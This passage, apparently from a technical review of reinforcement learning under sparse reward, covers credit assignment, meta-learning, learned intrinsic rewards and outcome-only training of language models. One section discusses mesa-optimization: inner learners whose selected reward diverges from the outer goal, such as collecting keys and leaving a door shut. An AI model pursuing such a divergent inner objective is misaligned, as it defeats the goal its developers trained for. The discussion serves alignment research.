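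The training method had to send value back to remembered events, but it never had to predict what an action would do. An observer could still easily take the agent's behavior for planning. The agent was also trained to reconstruct its observations, so the delayed reward was not its only source of useful features. The analysis covers only the agent's memory lookups and predicted values, so it cannot rule out some internal form of planning.

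### Remembering and assigning credit

TVT depends on memory, but memory alone doesn't solve the problem. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, separate how far back an agent must remember from how far ahead an action's effect appears. They call the second distance the *credit assignment length*. It is the smallest $n$ for which the best action $a^*$ earns more over the next $n$ steps than any worse action $a'$:

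$$G_n(h,a^*) > G_n(h,a')$$

where $G_n$ is the expected reward over those steps and $h$ is what the agent has observed and done so far.

Two nearly identical mazes test the difference between remembering information and assigning credit across a long delay. In the passive maze, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the far end of a long corridor. It must remember the direction, but it is penalized for falling behind immediately after any wrong move in the corridor, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active maze, the sign showing which way to turn is one step to the left of the start. Stepping left to read it brings no benefit until the final turn, so the credit assignment length is the whole attempt.

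Ni and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers, which can attend directly to any earlier input within their range. In the passive maze, transformers succeeded even when they had to remember the sign for 1,500 steps, while LSTMs began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. The transformers had enough memory for the task and could reach the final turn, so the likely obstacle was credit assignment. At lengths of around 100 in the active maze, transformers did better than LSTMs and adding layers helped, but neither was true at 250.

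The same pattern appeared in Key-to-Door. The transformers were small and trained with standard temporal-difference methods, so larger ones might do better. Still, the result shows that an agent can remember an event without learning to bring it about.

### Judging actions in hindsight

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the usual prediction. Instead of asking where an action leads, they train a network to estimate which action the agent took, given where it later ended up. They call this the *hindsight distribution*, $h(a \mid x,y)$, for action $a$ in state $x$ and a later state $y$. Comparing it with the policy gives the advantage of an action over the policy's average:

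$$A(x,a) = r(x,a) - r^\pi(x) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k\ge1}\left(\frac{h(a\mid x,X_k)}{\pi(a\mid x)}-1\right)\gamma^k R_k\right]$$

Here $r^\pi(x)$ is the policy's average immediate reward. Suppose the agent picks up the key with probability 0.25, and every attempt that reaches the open door includes the key. The hindsight probability is then 1, the ratio is 4, and the door's reward counts in favour of taking the key with a weight of 4 − 1 = 3. If a later state is equally likely with or without the key, the ratio is 1 and its reward has a weight of 1 − 1 = 0.

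Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on very short tasks. In one, the first choice determined the outcome at the end of a five-step chain of identical-looking states. The hindsight method learned the task, but an ordinary policy-gradient agent that relied on learned values after three steps did not.

The method has a weakness in richer environments. If the screen in the apple room shows that the agent is holding the key, the agent can reach that exact state only by taking the key. The key then gets credit for the apples as well. In 2023, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, proved that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, hindsight credit is no better than the simplest policy gradient. Their own method, counterfactual contribution analysis, replaces the later state with a *rewarding outcome* $u$, such as "got an apple" or "opened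 the door":

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1$$

Taking the key doesn't change the chance of getting an apple, so that action has zero weight for apples, even if the screen shows the key. When Meulemans and colleagues increased the distance between the key and the door, their method still performed well, while the original hindsight method and the other baselines got worse.

A related difficulty is separating skill from luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses information about the rest of an attempt to estimate how it would have gone after a different action, with outside factors held constant. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) simulates such alternatives explicitly. It replaces some of the actions in a finished attempt with fresh choices from the policy, measures how the return changes,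 and averages each action's effect over all the combinations of replacements. Suppose a reward of 1 requires both taking the key and opening the door, and the policy does each half the time. In a successful attempt, redrawing one choice lowers the average reward by 0.5 and redrawing both lowers it by 0.75, so each action gets a credit of 0.375.

This solved small tasks, including a combination lock, when combined with a method for replaying important parts of past attempts. Both parts were necessary. Earlier methods learned the same tasks much more slowly or failed. *TRACER* (2026) applies a similar comparison to language-model agents that use software tools. A learned model estimates how much cost the agent would have avoided by keeping a tool's information available, and this divides a single score for the whole session among many decisions.

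### A model that runs backward

RUDDER and synthetic returns predict reward, so they are closer to the reward-and-value models described at the beginning than to transition models. The hindsight distribution contains more information about the environment. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a\mid x,y)}{\pi(a\mid x)} = \frac{P(y\mid x,a)}{P(y\mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is the factor by which action $a$ changes the chance of reaching $y$. It therefore contains only part of a world model. A ratio of 4 could mean that taking the key raises the chance of an open door from 1% to 4%, or from 20% to 80%. Calculating the actual probability also requires $P(y\mid x)$.

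Decision-time planning predicts the results of possible actions, while a hindsight distribution gives the probability that each action came before a known result. Harutyunyan and colleagues expect the hindsight distribution to be easier to learn than forward predictions, because there are usually far fewer actions than possible future states. In principle, an agent could supply a desired result and take the action with the highest ratio. This would resemble the contrastive agents, whose scores rank actions in the same order if the same policy produced the data. But Harutyunyan and colleagues use the distribution only to assign credit, and the finished policy acts without it. Li, Lee and Bareinboim's method simulates alternative futures, but only after an attempt has ended.

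A less detailed model may even assign credit better. In a simplified setting with one early decision and one final reward, Meulemans and colleagues prove that describing the outcome in less detail never makes the policy updates noisier, provided the description still determines the reward. This result applies to the model that assigns credit, but the policy may still need detailed information about the room to reach the key.

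### The first rewarded attempt

All these methods need the agent to earn the reward at least once. If every return is zero, RUDDER's LSTM learns to predict zero at every step, so the differences between its predictions are zero too. Synthetic returns have no reward to explain, and every term in the hindsight sum is zero. TVT begins to learn Key-to-Door only after the agent has picked up the key by chance. None of these methods reduces the trillion attempts that a random agent would need to open the twenty-move lock for the first time.

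One success may not be enough to identify the cause. Every action in a single rewarded attempt preceded the reward, so a hindsight estimate based only on that attempt credits them all. Suppose the attempt included 60 irrelevant moves, each chosen at random from four options. On average, about 15 of them would recur by chance in a second success, and fewer than one would recur in all of the second, third, and fourth. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists learning hindsight probabilities from limited data as an open problem, and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) discusses the difficulty of estimating the hindsight ratio in practice.

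Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested delayed reward on Atari games that require less exploration than Montezuma's Revenge. When exploration is harder, they suggest starting with recordings of experts playing, from which RUDDER could identify the actions that led to reward. The recordings would supply the first examples of success, as recordings of human play did for Dreamer 4.

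## Experiments in which an outer learner produces an inner learner or an inner reward

RUDDER and similar methods assign credit to early actions using a rule their designers wrote. A network might also develop its own learning rule during training. In 2020, AI alignment researcher Abram Demski suggested how sparse reward could lead to this. If the training algorithm (the outer learner) rarely receives reward, it improves the network slowly. A network that contained an inner learner with its own, more frequent reward could improve faster and so get more of the sparse reward.

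In the room with the key, the outer learner gets useful feedback only when the door opens. An inner learner that treated picking up the key as a success could adjust its behaviour long before then by changing the network's memory instead of its weights. But such a network, like a planner that never opens the door, gains no advantage until it opens the door more often than the alternatives.

Demski thought a more likely explanation for inner learners was that the outer learner may change the weights too slowly, or by steps of the wrong size, and an inner learner could adapt at a better pace. An inner learner would then help even when reward is frequent.

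### Learning or just looking

Demski was responding to *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a forum post about research by Botvinick, a neuroscientist at DeepMind, and his colleagues, who had trained networks with memory on many related tasks. The networks kept improving at a new task even after the researchers froze their weights.

In the discussion of that post, Rohin Shah objected that this was ordinary behaviour for a trained agent. An agent choosing between slot machines has to take account of what each has paid so far, just as an agent playing Pong has to look at the ball. Shah accepted that the result could be called a learning algorithm, but he argued that anyone who knows basic reinforcement learning should have expected it, so it was no reason to think mesa-optimizers were more common than previously thought.

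Evan Hubinger's explanation was that the outer learner can respond to an action only after the agent has taken it, so if choosing well requires working something out during the attempt, the network has to do that itself. Another participant replied that an outer learner could update the weights after every step, and suggested that weights are a poor place to record recent events because gradient descent changes them only slightly at a time, whereas a network can rewrite its memory freely.

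These explanations require tasks that differ in ways the agent can discover only by acting, but they don't require rare rewards. The task requirement is close to the diversity condition that Hubinger and colleagues proposed.

### Agents that adapt with frozen weights

*Meta-reinforcement learning* trains an agent to adapt. The outer learner draws a task $M$ from a large collection and gives the agent $n$ attempts at it, which together make up a *lifetime*. The agent keeps its memory between attempts. Training maximises the average total return

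$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(\tau_i)\right]$$

where $\theta$ is the network's weights and $G(\tau_i)$ is the return of attempt $i$. Two groups introduced the modern version in 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues, who called their method RL², and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, whose team included Botvinick. In both cases, a recurrent network received its last action and reward as inputs. Agents trained with RL² in mazes usually reached the target faster on their second attempt at a maze than on their first, with no change to their weights.

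One test by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues shows that such agents can learn to give up immediate reward for information. The agent had five pulls on a machine with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm gave 5. Pulling the eleventh arm first and the best arm four times yields 20.55 on average, while trying the first ten arms one by one and staying with the best once it is found yields 11. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first, although that arm had the lowest average reward.

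Such an agent is an inner learner, but it need not search. Suppose it plays two slot machines for ten pulls, and each machine pays out with a fixed, unknown probability. The agent only has to remember how often each machine has paid and how often it hasn't. Over the ten pulls it can face at most 715 combinations of these four counts, so a table with 715 entries could list the best choice for each. The agent would learn about new machines by counting, then look up its move.

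*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik and colleagues, 2020) compared recurrent networks with the best possible learners on simple prediction and slot-machine tasks. The networks made almost the same choices as the best learners, and their memory states corresponded closely to what those learners would have recorded. The similarity in memory is stronger evidence of an inner learner than scores alone. But the best learner for a slot machine can consist of counts and a fixed rule, so the match isn't evidence of search.

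A second experiment by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues seems to come closer to planning. The agent chose between two actions. Each usually led to its own room but sometimes to the other one, and the room more likely to contain a reward changed from time to time. Suppose the first action unexpectedly leads to the second room, and the agent finds a reward there. A learner that repeats rewarded actions would take the first action again. The agent tended to switch to the second action, as would a planner with a model of where each action usually leads.

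However, Akam, Costa and Dayan had shown in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that a habit can look like planning in such tasks. An agent could keep track of which room currently gives rewards and learn one fixed action for each case. It would switch actions correctly without predicting where either one led. To tell habit from planning, researchers would have to change where the actions lead or examine the network's memory, as others did with the Sokoban agents.

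DeepMind's AdA, presented in 2023, adapts to new tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, cite it as proof that meta-reinforcement learning can produce human-like adaptation to complex, unfamiliar tasks. DeepMind trained AdA on a curriculum of tasks suited to the agent's current ability. This gave the outer learner regular successes to learn from, so AdA's inner learner did not emerge from very rare reward.

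### A runner that doesn't know which way to go

*Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng et al., 2020) tested what happens when the outer learner's reward is sparse. In the clearest experiment, a simulated two-legged runner has to run forward in half the tasks and backward in the other half. Until it is more than 5 units from its starting point, it receives no reward for running, only a small penalty for effort. Beyond that distance, its reward depends on its speed in the correct direction. The best strategy is to run far enough one way to find out whether that direction is correct, then turn round if it isn't.

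Six existing methods, including RL², scored slightly below zero. One of them, VariBAD, trains a separate network to summarise the agent's belief about the current task. Zintgraf and colleagues added two exploration bonuses to VariBAD and called the result HyperX. The first bonus rewards new combinations of physical state and belief, which HyperX detects by random network distillation. The second rewards the agent for reaching places where the belief network makes poor predictions.

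| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| RL² | −0.7 |
| VariBAD | −1.1 |
| Agent given the correct belief, no bonus | −3.0 |
| Agent given the correct belief, bonus for new states | 639 |
| Agent given the correct belief, bonus for new combinations | 824 |
| RL², bonus for new combinations | 477 |
| HyperX, bonus for new combinations only | 462 |
| HyperX, prediction-error bonus only | −0.7 |
| HyperX, both bonuses | 819.6 |

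The agent with the correct belief is the most informative case for Demski's conjecture. Its designers had already solved how to interpret evidence about the task, but without a bonus the agent failed because it never learned to gather that evidence. The outer learner did not produce an agent that explored when it had only the rare reward, but the same outer learner did so after the designers added suitable bonuses.

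The first bonus covers combinations of physical state and belief because a place can be worth visiting again once the agent knows more. If the runner has gone left and discovered that it should go right, being on the right with that belief is a new combination, even if the runner has been there many times without it. A bonus for new physical states alone doesn't encourage the runner to go back there. When agents were trained with that bonus, those that had chosen the wrong direction often returned to the unrewarded zone and stayed there.

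An inner learner can still emerge under sparse reward when the agent finds enough of that reward by accident during training. VariBAD solved two other sparse tasks without a bonus, one with a point that moves to a hidden goal and one with a robot arm. On a harder task with a four-legged robot, RL² learned to reach only goals close to the start. VariBAD sometimes learned to search in a spiral, though less efficiently than HyperX.

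### When frequent reward discourages exploration

Norman and Clune describe a failure with a different cause. Suppose a machine has one safe arm that always gives a reward of 0.5 and ten unknown arms, of which one always gives 1 and nine give nothing. The agent has 100 pulls. Pulling only the safe arm yields a total of 50, while trying each unknown arm once and then staying with the best yields 91.

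An untrained agent doesn't yet know how to stay with the best arm. If it explores for ten pulls and then uses the best arm for a fraction $p$ of the remaining 90, earning nothing from the others, it gets $1+90p$. That exceeds 50 only if $p$ is above about 0.54. Until the agent reaches that level, training teaches it not to explore, so it gets no practice at using what it would find. A half-built planner faces a similar difficulty, but here the agent receives reward on nearly every pull.

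Norman and Clune avoid this problem by training two policies. The *exploit policy* tries to get as much reward as possible in one attempt, using information from earlier attempts. The *explore policy* gets credit when its latest attempt helps the exploit policy do better, regardless of how much reward that attempt collected. After training, the agent explores for a fixed number of attempts and then exploits for the rest.

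On a slot-machine task with a safe arm, the two-policy agent averaged 127.7 and RL² averaged 56.1. Two standard hand-written methods scored 116.8 and 123.3, so the learner RL² produced was much worse than either. In a maze task, the two-policy agent scored 0.47, HyperX 0.07 and RL² 0. HyperX's exploration bonus fades during training, and the ordinary reward can still teach the agent to avoid exploring.

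Norman and Clune state that sparsity does not cause this failure. When they changed two of their three tasks so that exploring no longer reduced reward, the existing methods improved considerably. This somewhat supports the argument that training on frequent reward can stop at a small, easy gain.

### Choosing a reward instead of a policy

The outer learner can also leave the inner learning algorithm alone and choose what it gets rewarded for. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg set out this approach in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They took evolution as their model. Let $F(h)$ be an outer score, or *fitness*, for a whole lifetime $h$. The best inner reward is

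$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{M}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim A(r,M)}\big[F(h)\big]$$

where $A(r,M)$ is the inner learner, which starts each life in environment $M$ knowing nothing and learns from reward $r$. Singh and colleagues searched through a large set of candidate rewards as a stand-in for evolution.

In one experiment, fitness depended on eating food from boxes, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life. The best inner reward also encouraged agents to open boxes, so they already knew how to open them when the food appeared. In another experiment, fitness depended only on avoiding hunger, but thirsty agents couldn't eat. The best inner reward also encouraged agents to avoid thirst. The extra rewards helped because the agents had short lives. With unlimited time to learn, rewarding them for fitness alone might have been enough.

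A version of the room shows how much this can help when the outer score is sparse. In this version, the right twenty moves change between lifetimes but stay the same within each one, and each lifetime has ten million attempts. The outer score counts opened doors. The inner learner tries random moves and repeats any sequence that earns a reward.

- **Reward for the door only.** The agent opens the door in about one lifetime in 110,000. The average score is about 45 doors per lifetime, and almost every lifetime scores zero.
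- **Reward for keys and doors.** The agent needs about a million attempts to find the key and another million to get from there to the door. It then opens the door in each of the remaining 7.9 million or so attempts.

An outer process that counts only doors would therefore select an inner reward for keys. If it chose at random among extra rewards for a hundred kinds of event, it would take about a hundred lifetimes on average, or a billion attempts, to try the reward for keys, far fewer than the 1.1 trillion attempts a random agent needs to open a single door. This is the most favourable form of Demski's conjecture, but it assumes that a working inner learner and a short list of possible rewards already exist.

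The selected reward also differs from the outer goal. Every room used in selection had one key, so a reward for each key did exactly as well as a reward for only the first, and selection did not favor either. If the agent were put in a new room with five keys at one end, an unlocked door at the other, and time to visit only one end, it would collect the five keys and leave the door shut.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network that computed an inner reward from everything that had happened in an agent's life. They trained it to raise the scores of agents that learned from this reward. In one task, the agent had to find a hidden goal that stayed in the same place throughout its life. The learned reward encouraged the agent to search until it found the goal, then to return to it.

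In another of their tasks, object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with the values fixed for each lifetime. Always choosing C earns 0.25 per attempt on average. An agent that learns the values of both A and C, then keeps choosing the better one, earns about 0.40. The learned reward led agents to try A and C and avoid B, which a bonus for novelty alone would not do. It also worked for agents whose actions the researchers had rearranged, because it specified what to seek and each agent learned for itself how to get it. In all these tasks, the outer process could compare many lifetimes with different scores.

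Evolution also had differences in reproductive success to select on, unlike an outer learner whose every candidate scores zero. Reproduction may be a distant and uncertain result of any one action, but every ancestor of a living rat reproduced, and some rats always left more offspring than others. Natural selection could therefore favour hunger, curiosity and the abilities behind latent learning.

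### Inner learners and inner search

These experiments demonstrate different parts of what Demski described. In RL² and its successors, training produces the inner learner, but nobody has shown that this learner has a reward of its own. In Singh and colleagues' and Zheng and colleagues' work, the outer process selects an inner reward, but the designers supplied the learning algorithm that uses it. None of the experiments shows sparse reward producing both an inner learner and an inner reward.

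Hubinger and colleagues had described the two 2016 experiments as the closest existing research had come to producing a mesa-optimizer, but whether an inner learner counts as one depends on how it works. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski distinguishes systems that search through many options and select one from systems that steer toward a result as they go, as a thermostat does. He points out that Hubinger and colleagues deliberately restricted their definition to the first kind. Neither the table of 715 entries nor an agent that raises its estimate of a slot machine's payout after each win would qualify.

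Such agents can still be harmful, even though the definition excludes them. An agent that learns from an inner reward for keys can get steadily better at collecting them in a new room, even if it never compares two plans. Demski considered an inner reinforcement learner more worrying than a thermostat because it can adapt to new situations and find behaviour that training never tested.

Researchers could look for an inner reward with the methods they used on the Sokoban networks. They would train a recurrent agent on many versions of the room, rewarding it only for opening the door, and look for a signal in its memory that rises when the agent picks up the key. They would then artificially raise that signal after some other event, such as touching a wall. If the agent sought out walls for the rest of its life, the signal would be working as a reward. Repeating the test on agents that also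 received an outer reward for the key would show whether sparse reward makes such a signal more likely.

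## Language models trained on outcome-only reward

Developers now train large language models with a sparse reward of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. The model writes a solution that may run to thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and a program checks only the final result, by comparing a number with the known answer or running code on test cases. Each token is an action, so the reward is delayed, and on hard problems it is also rare. Unlike the agents trained from scratch on Atari games, these models have already learned to predict large amounts of text, so it's hard to tell what the reward adds.

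### What a group of failures teaches

A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does without a value function. The model makes $G$ attempts at the same problem, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes every token of an attempt more likely if this advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of 16 attempts with one success, the mean reward is 0.0625, so without the division the success gets an advantage of 0.9375 and each failure gets −0.0625.

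If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programs add a small constant to avoid dividing by it.) *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) gives the gradient, leaving out two technical terms:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t} \hat{A}_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})\right]$$

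where $q$ is the problem and $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$. With every $\hat{A}_i$ at zero, the sum is zero, as it was for failed attempts in the room with the key. A group in which every attempt succeeds also teaches nothing.

Suppose the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 contains any success is

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 0.016$$

so about 98.4% of the groups are wasted. A training step with 48 such problems would contain at least one success about half the time. If the model succeeded once in a million attempts, only about one step in 1,300 would. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the general condition: training stalls when $G$ times the success rate is far below 1 on most problems. Its remedy is to add hints to hard problems during training while keeping the reward unchanged. *S-GRPO* (2026) describes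 the same collapse in models that interpret specialised images, and adds supervised examples.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints performed worse when they had a larger share of problems on which every attempt failed, with a correlation of −0.86. This is weak evidence that the zero updates from those problems cause harm, because a weaker model fails more problems regardless of why it is weaker.

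A model can improve on a problem even when that problem produces a zero update. It uses the same weights for every problem, so success on an easier problem can change how it attempts a harder one.

### The dispute over new abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after outcome-only training using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the model solves it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

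Which model scores higher can depend on $k$, the number of attempts per problem. Suppose that before training, a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 90% of the problems and no chance on the rest. After training, it has an 80% chance on each of 60% of them and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 48% and the original scores 4.5%. With 128 attempts, the trained model scores 60% and the original scores about 90%.

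Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k=128$. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. The researchers also read the solutions to 25 school-level problems that one original model had rarely solved and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' successes. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made existing solutions more reliable and narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Training on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k throughout.

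Whether a model can "already" solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. A random policy in the room with the key produces the right twenty moves once in 1.1 trillion attempts, which nobody would call an ability to open the door. Yue and colleagues anticipate this objection and point out that their original models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which makes their result convincing for the benchmarks they used. It also limits what they could have found, because training can add little, by this measure, to a model that already solves nearly every problem within 1,024 attempts.

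Later work looked at problems beyond that range. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite ProRL, a 2025 study in which longer training extended what a model could do on letter puzzles it had handled badly before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that training on problems ordered by difficulty can take a model beyond its original abilities.

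### Starting from zero

Sun and colleagues made their test as unfamiliar as they could by turning Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by coloured tape, into a new programming language and writing new puzzles for it. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters found no complete solution in 128 attempts per puzzle, and training it using plain GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress.

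They then gave partial credit for the fraction of test cases a program passed. The model improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Starting from a model trained this way, they returned to the pass/fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would produce a correct program about every 13 steps, which is enough to get pass/fail training started.

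This result is useful for the argument about sparse reward because the reward changed while the model and the puzzles stayed the same. The model needed the frequent reward to reach its first successes. With that reward alone, though, its programs passed some tests and then stopped improving, much like the reflex that heads for the key but never opens the door. The model improved further with the pass/fail reward. Sun and colleagues measured only whether the programs worked, so the model may have learned a good procedure for these puzzles without any planning.

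The warm-up with partial credit failed on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution. Training on easier puzzles first could work instead, but only if they were related to the target family, which asks for a particular sequence of colours. Practice on matching colour patterns led to success, but practice on reading colours as binary numbers did not, although those puzzles were about as difficult.

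*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a task that requires search more directly. The model sees a list of connections that form a star, with several branches leading out from a centre, and has to write the path from the centre to a given end point. On stars with ten branches of length ten, a model with 1.5 billion parameters never succeeded. Copying out a random branch correctly would give the right answer a tenth of the time, so the model apparently couldn't follow even one long branch.

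Plain outcome reward failed on these stars, as did two methods that score intermediate steps and one that encourages varied answers. One of the step-scoring methods uses a second model to judge whether each step makes success more likely. Prakash and Buvanesh tried judges that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard stars, so at least half of the steps received some feedback. The trained model still solved none of the hard stars and often ended up repeating the same characters. Frequent feedback is therefore not enough if the judge solves the task too differently from the learner.

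Adding easier stars to the training data did work, with the right choice of stars:

| Stars added to the hard ones | Result on the hard stars | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 branches of length 5 | No success | Often tried two branches, then answered |
| 5 branches of length 2 | No success | Looked up one connection, without backtracking |
| 5 branches of length 5 | Learned to solve them | |
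| All three kinds | Learned to solve them | |

Every row used the same pass/fail reward, but the tasks differed in whether a shortcut could earn it. A fixed habit can succeed when there are only two branches, and a lookup is enough for a path of length two, whereas training on five longer branches rewards a procedure that also works on ten. This is close to the diversity condition of Hubinger and colleagues, and it is some of the more direct evidence that the choice of tasks matters more than the rarity of the reward. The judge that solved 65% of the hard stars had trained only on stars with five branches of length five, so it acquired most of the ability without any reward from the hard task.

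According to Prakash and Buvanesh, the likely skills are following a branch to its end without errors, going back, and trying the branches one by one. A model that does this in writing is searching at decision time, and its text stores the intermediate results. Finding out whether the network also searches before it writes each token would require interventions like those on the Sokoban agents. The study covers one small model and one kind of puzzle, and the researchers leave open how far the results extend to mathematics or programming.

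### Knowledge from predicting text

Pretraining on text changes the problem by making some actions far more likely than others before any reward arrives, and by supplying information about what actions do.

Earlier learning can have a very large effect on exploration. A random agent in the room with the key has a 0.25 probability of getting each move right. If earlier learning raised that to 0.7, the chance of twenty right moves would be $0.7^{20}$, or about one in 1,250. At 0.9, it would be about one in eight. The reward would be just as sparse, since it would still come only at the end, but the agent would no longer face a hard-exploration task. Earlier learning gave the 1.5-billion-parameter model no such advantage on the hard stars, and it failed as completely as DQN did on Montezuma's Revenge.

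Gao and colleagues provide a direct measurement of the knowledge about actions. In their look-ahead test on ALFWorld, where a critic compares the consequences of four proposed actions, they also varied where the critic's view of those consequences came from:

| How the agent chose among four proposals | Success |
|---|---|
| Most common proposal, no prediction | 56.9% |
| Consequences predicted by the language model before any training on the environment | 61.7% |
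| Consequences predicted after training on the environment | 66.4% |
| Real consequences, from a copy of the environment | 70.4% |

The untrained predictor provided about a third of the gain available from knowing the real consequences, so the language model already had a weak but usable transition model of household tasks before it was trained on them. Text describes kitchens and microwaves at length, but the untrained predictor would probably help much less in an environment as strange as Manufactoria.

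In pretrained language models, outcome reward may only have to select for using a world model and search procedures that the model already has. Pretraining data contains worked solutions in which people try something, notice a mistake and start again. Yue and colleagues found long, self-correcting solutions to hard competition problems in the output of a model that had received no outcome-only training. Researchers who find planning in a trained language model should therefore check for it in the original model before attributing it to the reward.

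### Training agents to predict observations

A language model that acts in an environment reads a new observation after every action. Outcome-only training uses these observations as input but never trains the model to predict them. Several recent methods do, by adding a term to the loss for each step:

$$-\lambda \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the history so far, $a_t$ the action, $o_{t+1}$ the next observation and $\lambda$ a weight. This is the language-model version of the auxiliary losses that helped agents trained from scratch, and it gives feedback even when the attempt fails.

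Gao and colleagues describe three methods, ECHO, PaW and DGS-WM, that train the policy itself to predict what its actions produce. DGS-WM keeps only the parts of an observation that best support the model's next response. Other methods train prediction first. Early Experience proposes this as a warm-up before the agent learns to imitate good behaviour. RWML first rewards the model for predictions that resemble the real next state, then trains it on the task.

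In their own comparison, Gao and colleagues added PaW's prediction loss to PPO, and success on ALFWorld rose from 63.5% to 85.4%. The PaW figure comes from one run and the PPO figure is an average of three, but the best PPO run reached only 70.1%. Still, PPO reached 83.1% when given about 43% more interaction with the environment, and CAPO, a refinement of PPO with no prediction loss, reached 87.2% with no extra interaction. Predicting observations was one way, but not the only way, to help the agent learn from less experience.

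On ScienceWorld, a harder set of science tasks, PaW scored 35.6% and plain PPO 39.3%. Its observations include long room descriptions that are mostly irrelevant to the task. The prediction loss may have trained the model on this irrelevant detail, as image reconstruction did when DreamerV3 reproduced passing cars but not the robot's body. WM-PPO, which uses its world model only in training, improved on PPO in both environments. When Gao and colleagues froze that world model after the warm-up, success on ScienceWorld was 38.7%, no better than PPO, because the policy began reaching situations that the model predicted less well.

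Even a well-trained world model is poor at predicting what the agent has not yet seen. On ALFWorld, the trained predictor was exactly right about 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but about 26% of those that revealed new objects. It can predict that a cabinet will open but not what is inside, so the agent still has to look inside.

In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues that language agents will need learned world models wherever real attempts are slow or expensive, as in robotics or in training other machine-learning systems. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each takes an hour, the first success takes about six weeks on average when attempts run one after another. Yang's paper is a proposal, however, and the same difficulty applies to the world model, which has to learn from some real attempts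 before it can replace others.

### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts an agent into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Unlike all the tasks discussed so far, it doesn't specify a goal. The agent has to act to find out what its moves do and what counts as success. People can solve all of the environments.

At release, leading language models scored below 1%. Poor exploration could explain such a low score, but so could failing to work out the goal or to keep track of what earlier moves did.

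Scores on a benchmark like this also depend on the *harness*. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code that wraps around a model and controls how it is called. The harness builds the prompts, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the task. The same model can therefore do better with one harness than with another, without any change to its weights or training. An agent that has to work out a game's rules by trial and error needs a good record of what it has tried, and the harness can keep part of that record outside the network.

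Even with the same harness, a high score could result from several kinds of training. The developer could have trained the model on many games with a reward only for winning, or with a reward for each level or new discovery. The model could also have gained more knowledge of how games usually work from better pretraining, or learned from recorded solutions. Similarly, a high score on Montezuma's Revenge can come from a novelty bonus or from Go-Explore's saved states. To show that sparse reward was responsible, a developer would need a test like the one proposed for the Sokoban networks, training copies of one pretrained model under different reward schedules and running them with the same harness.
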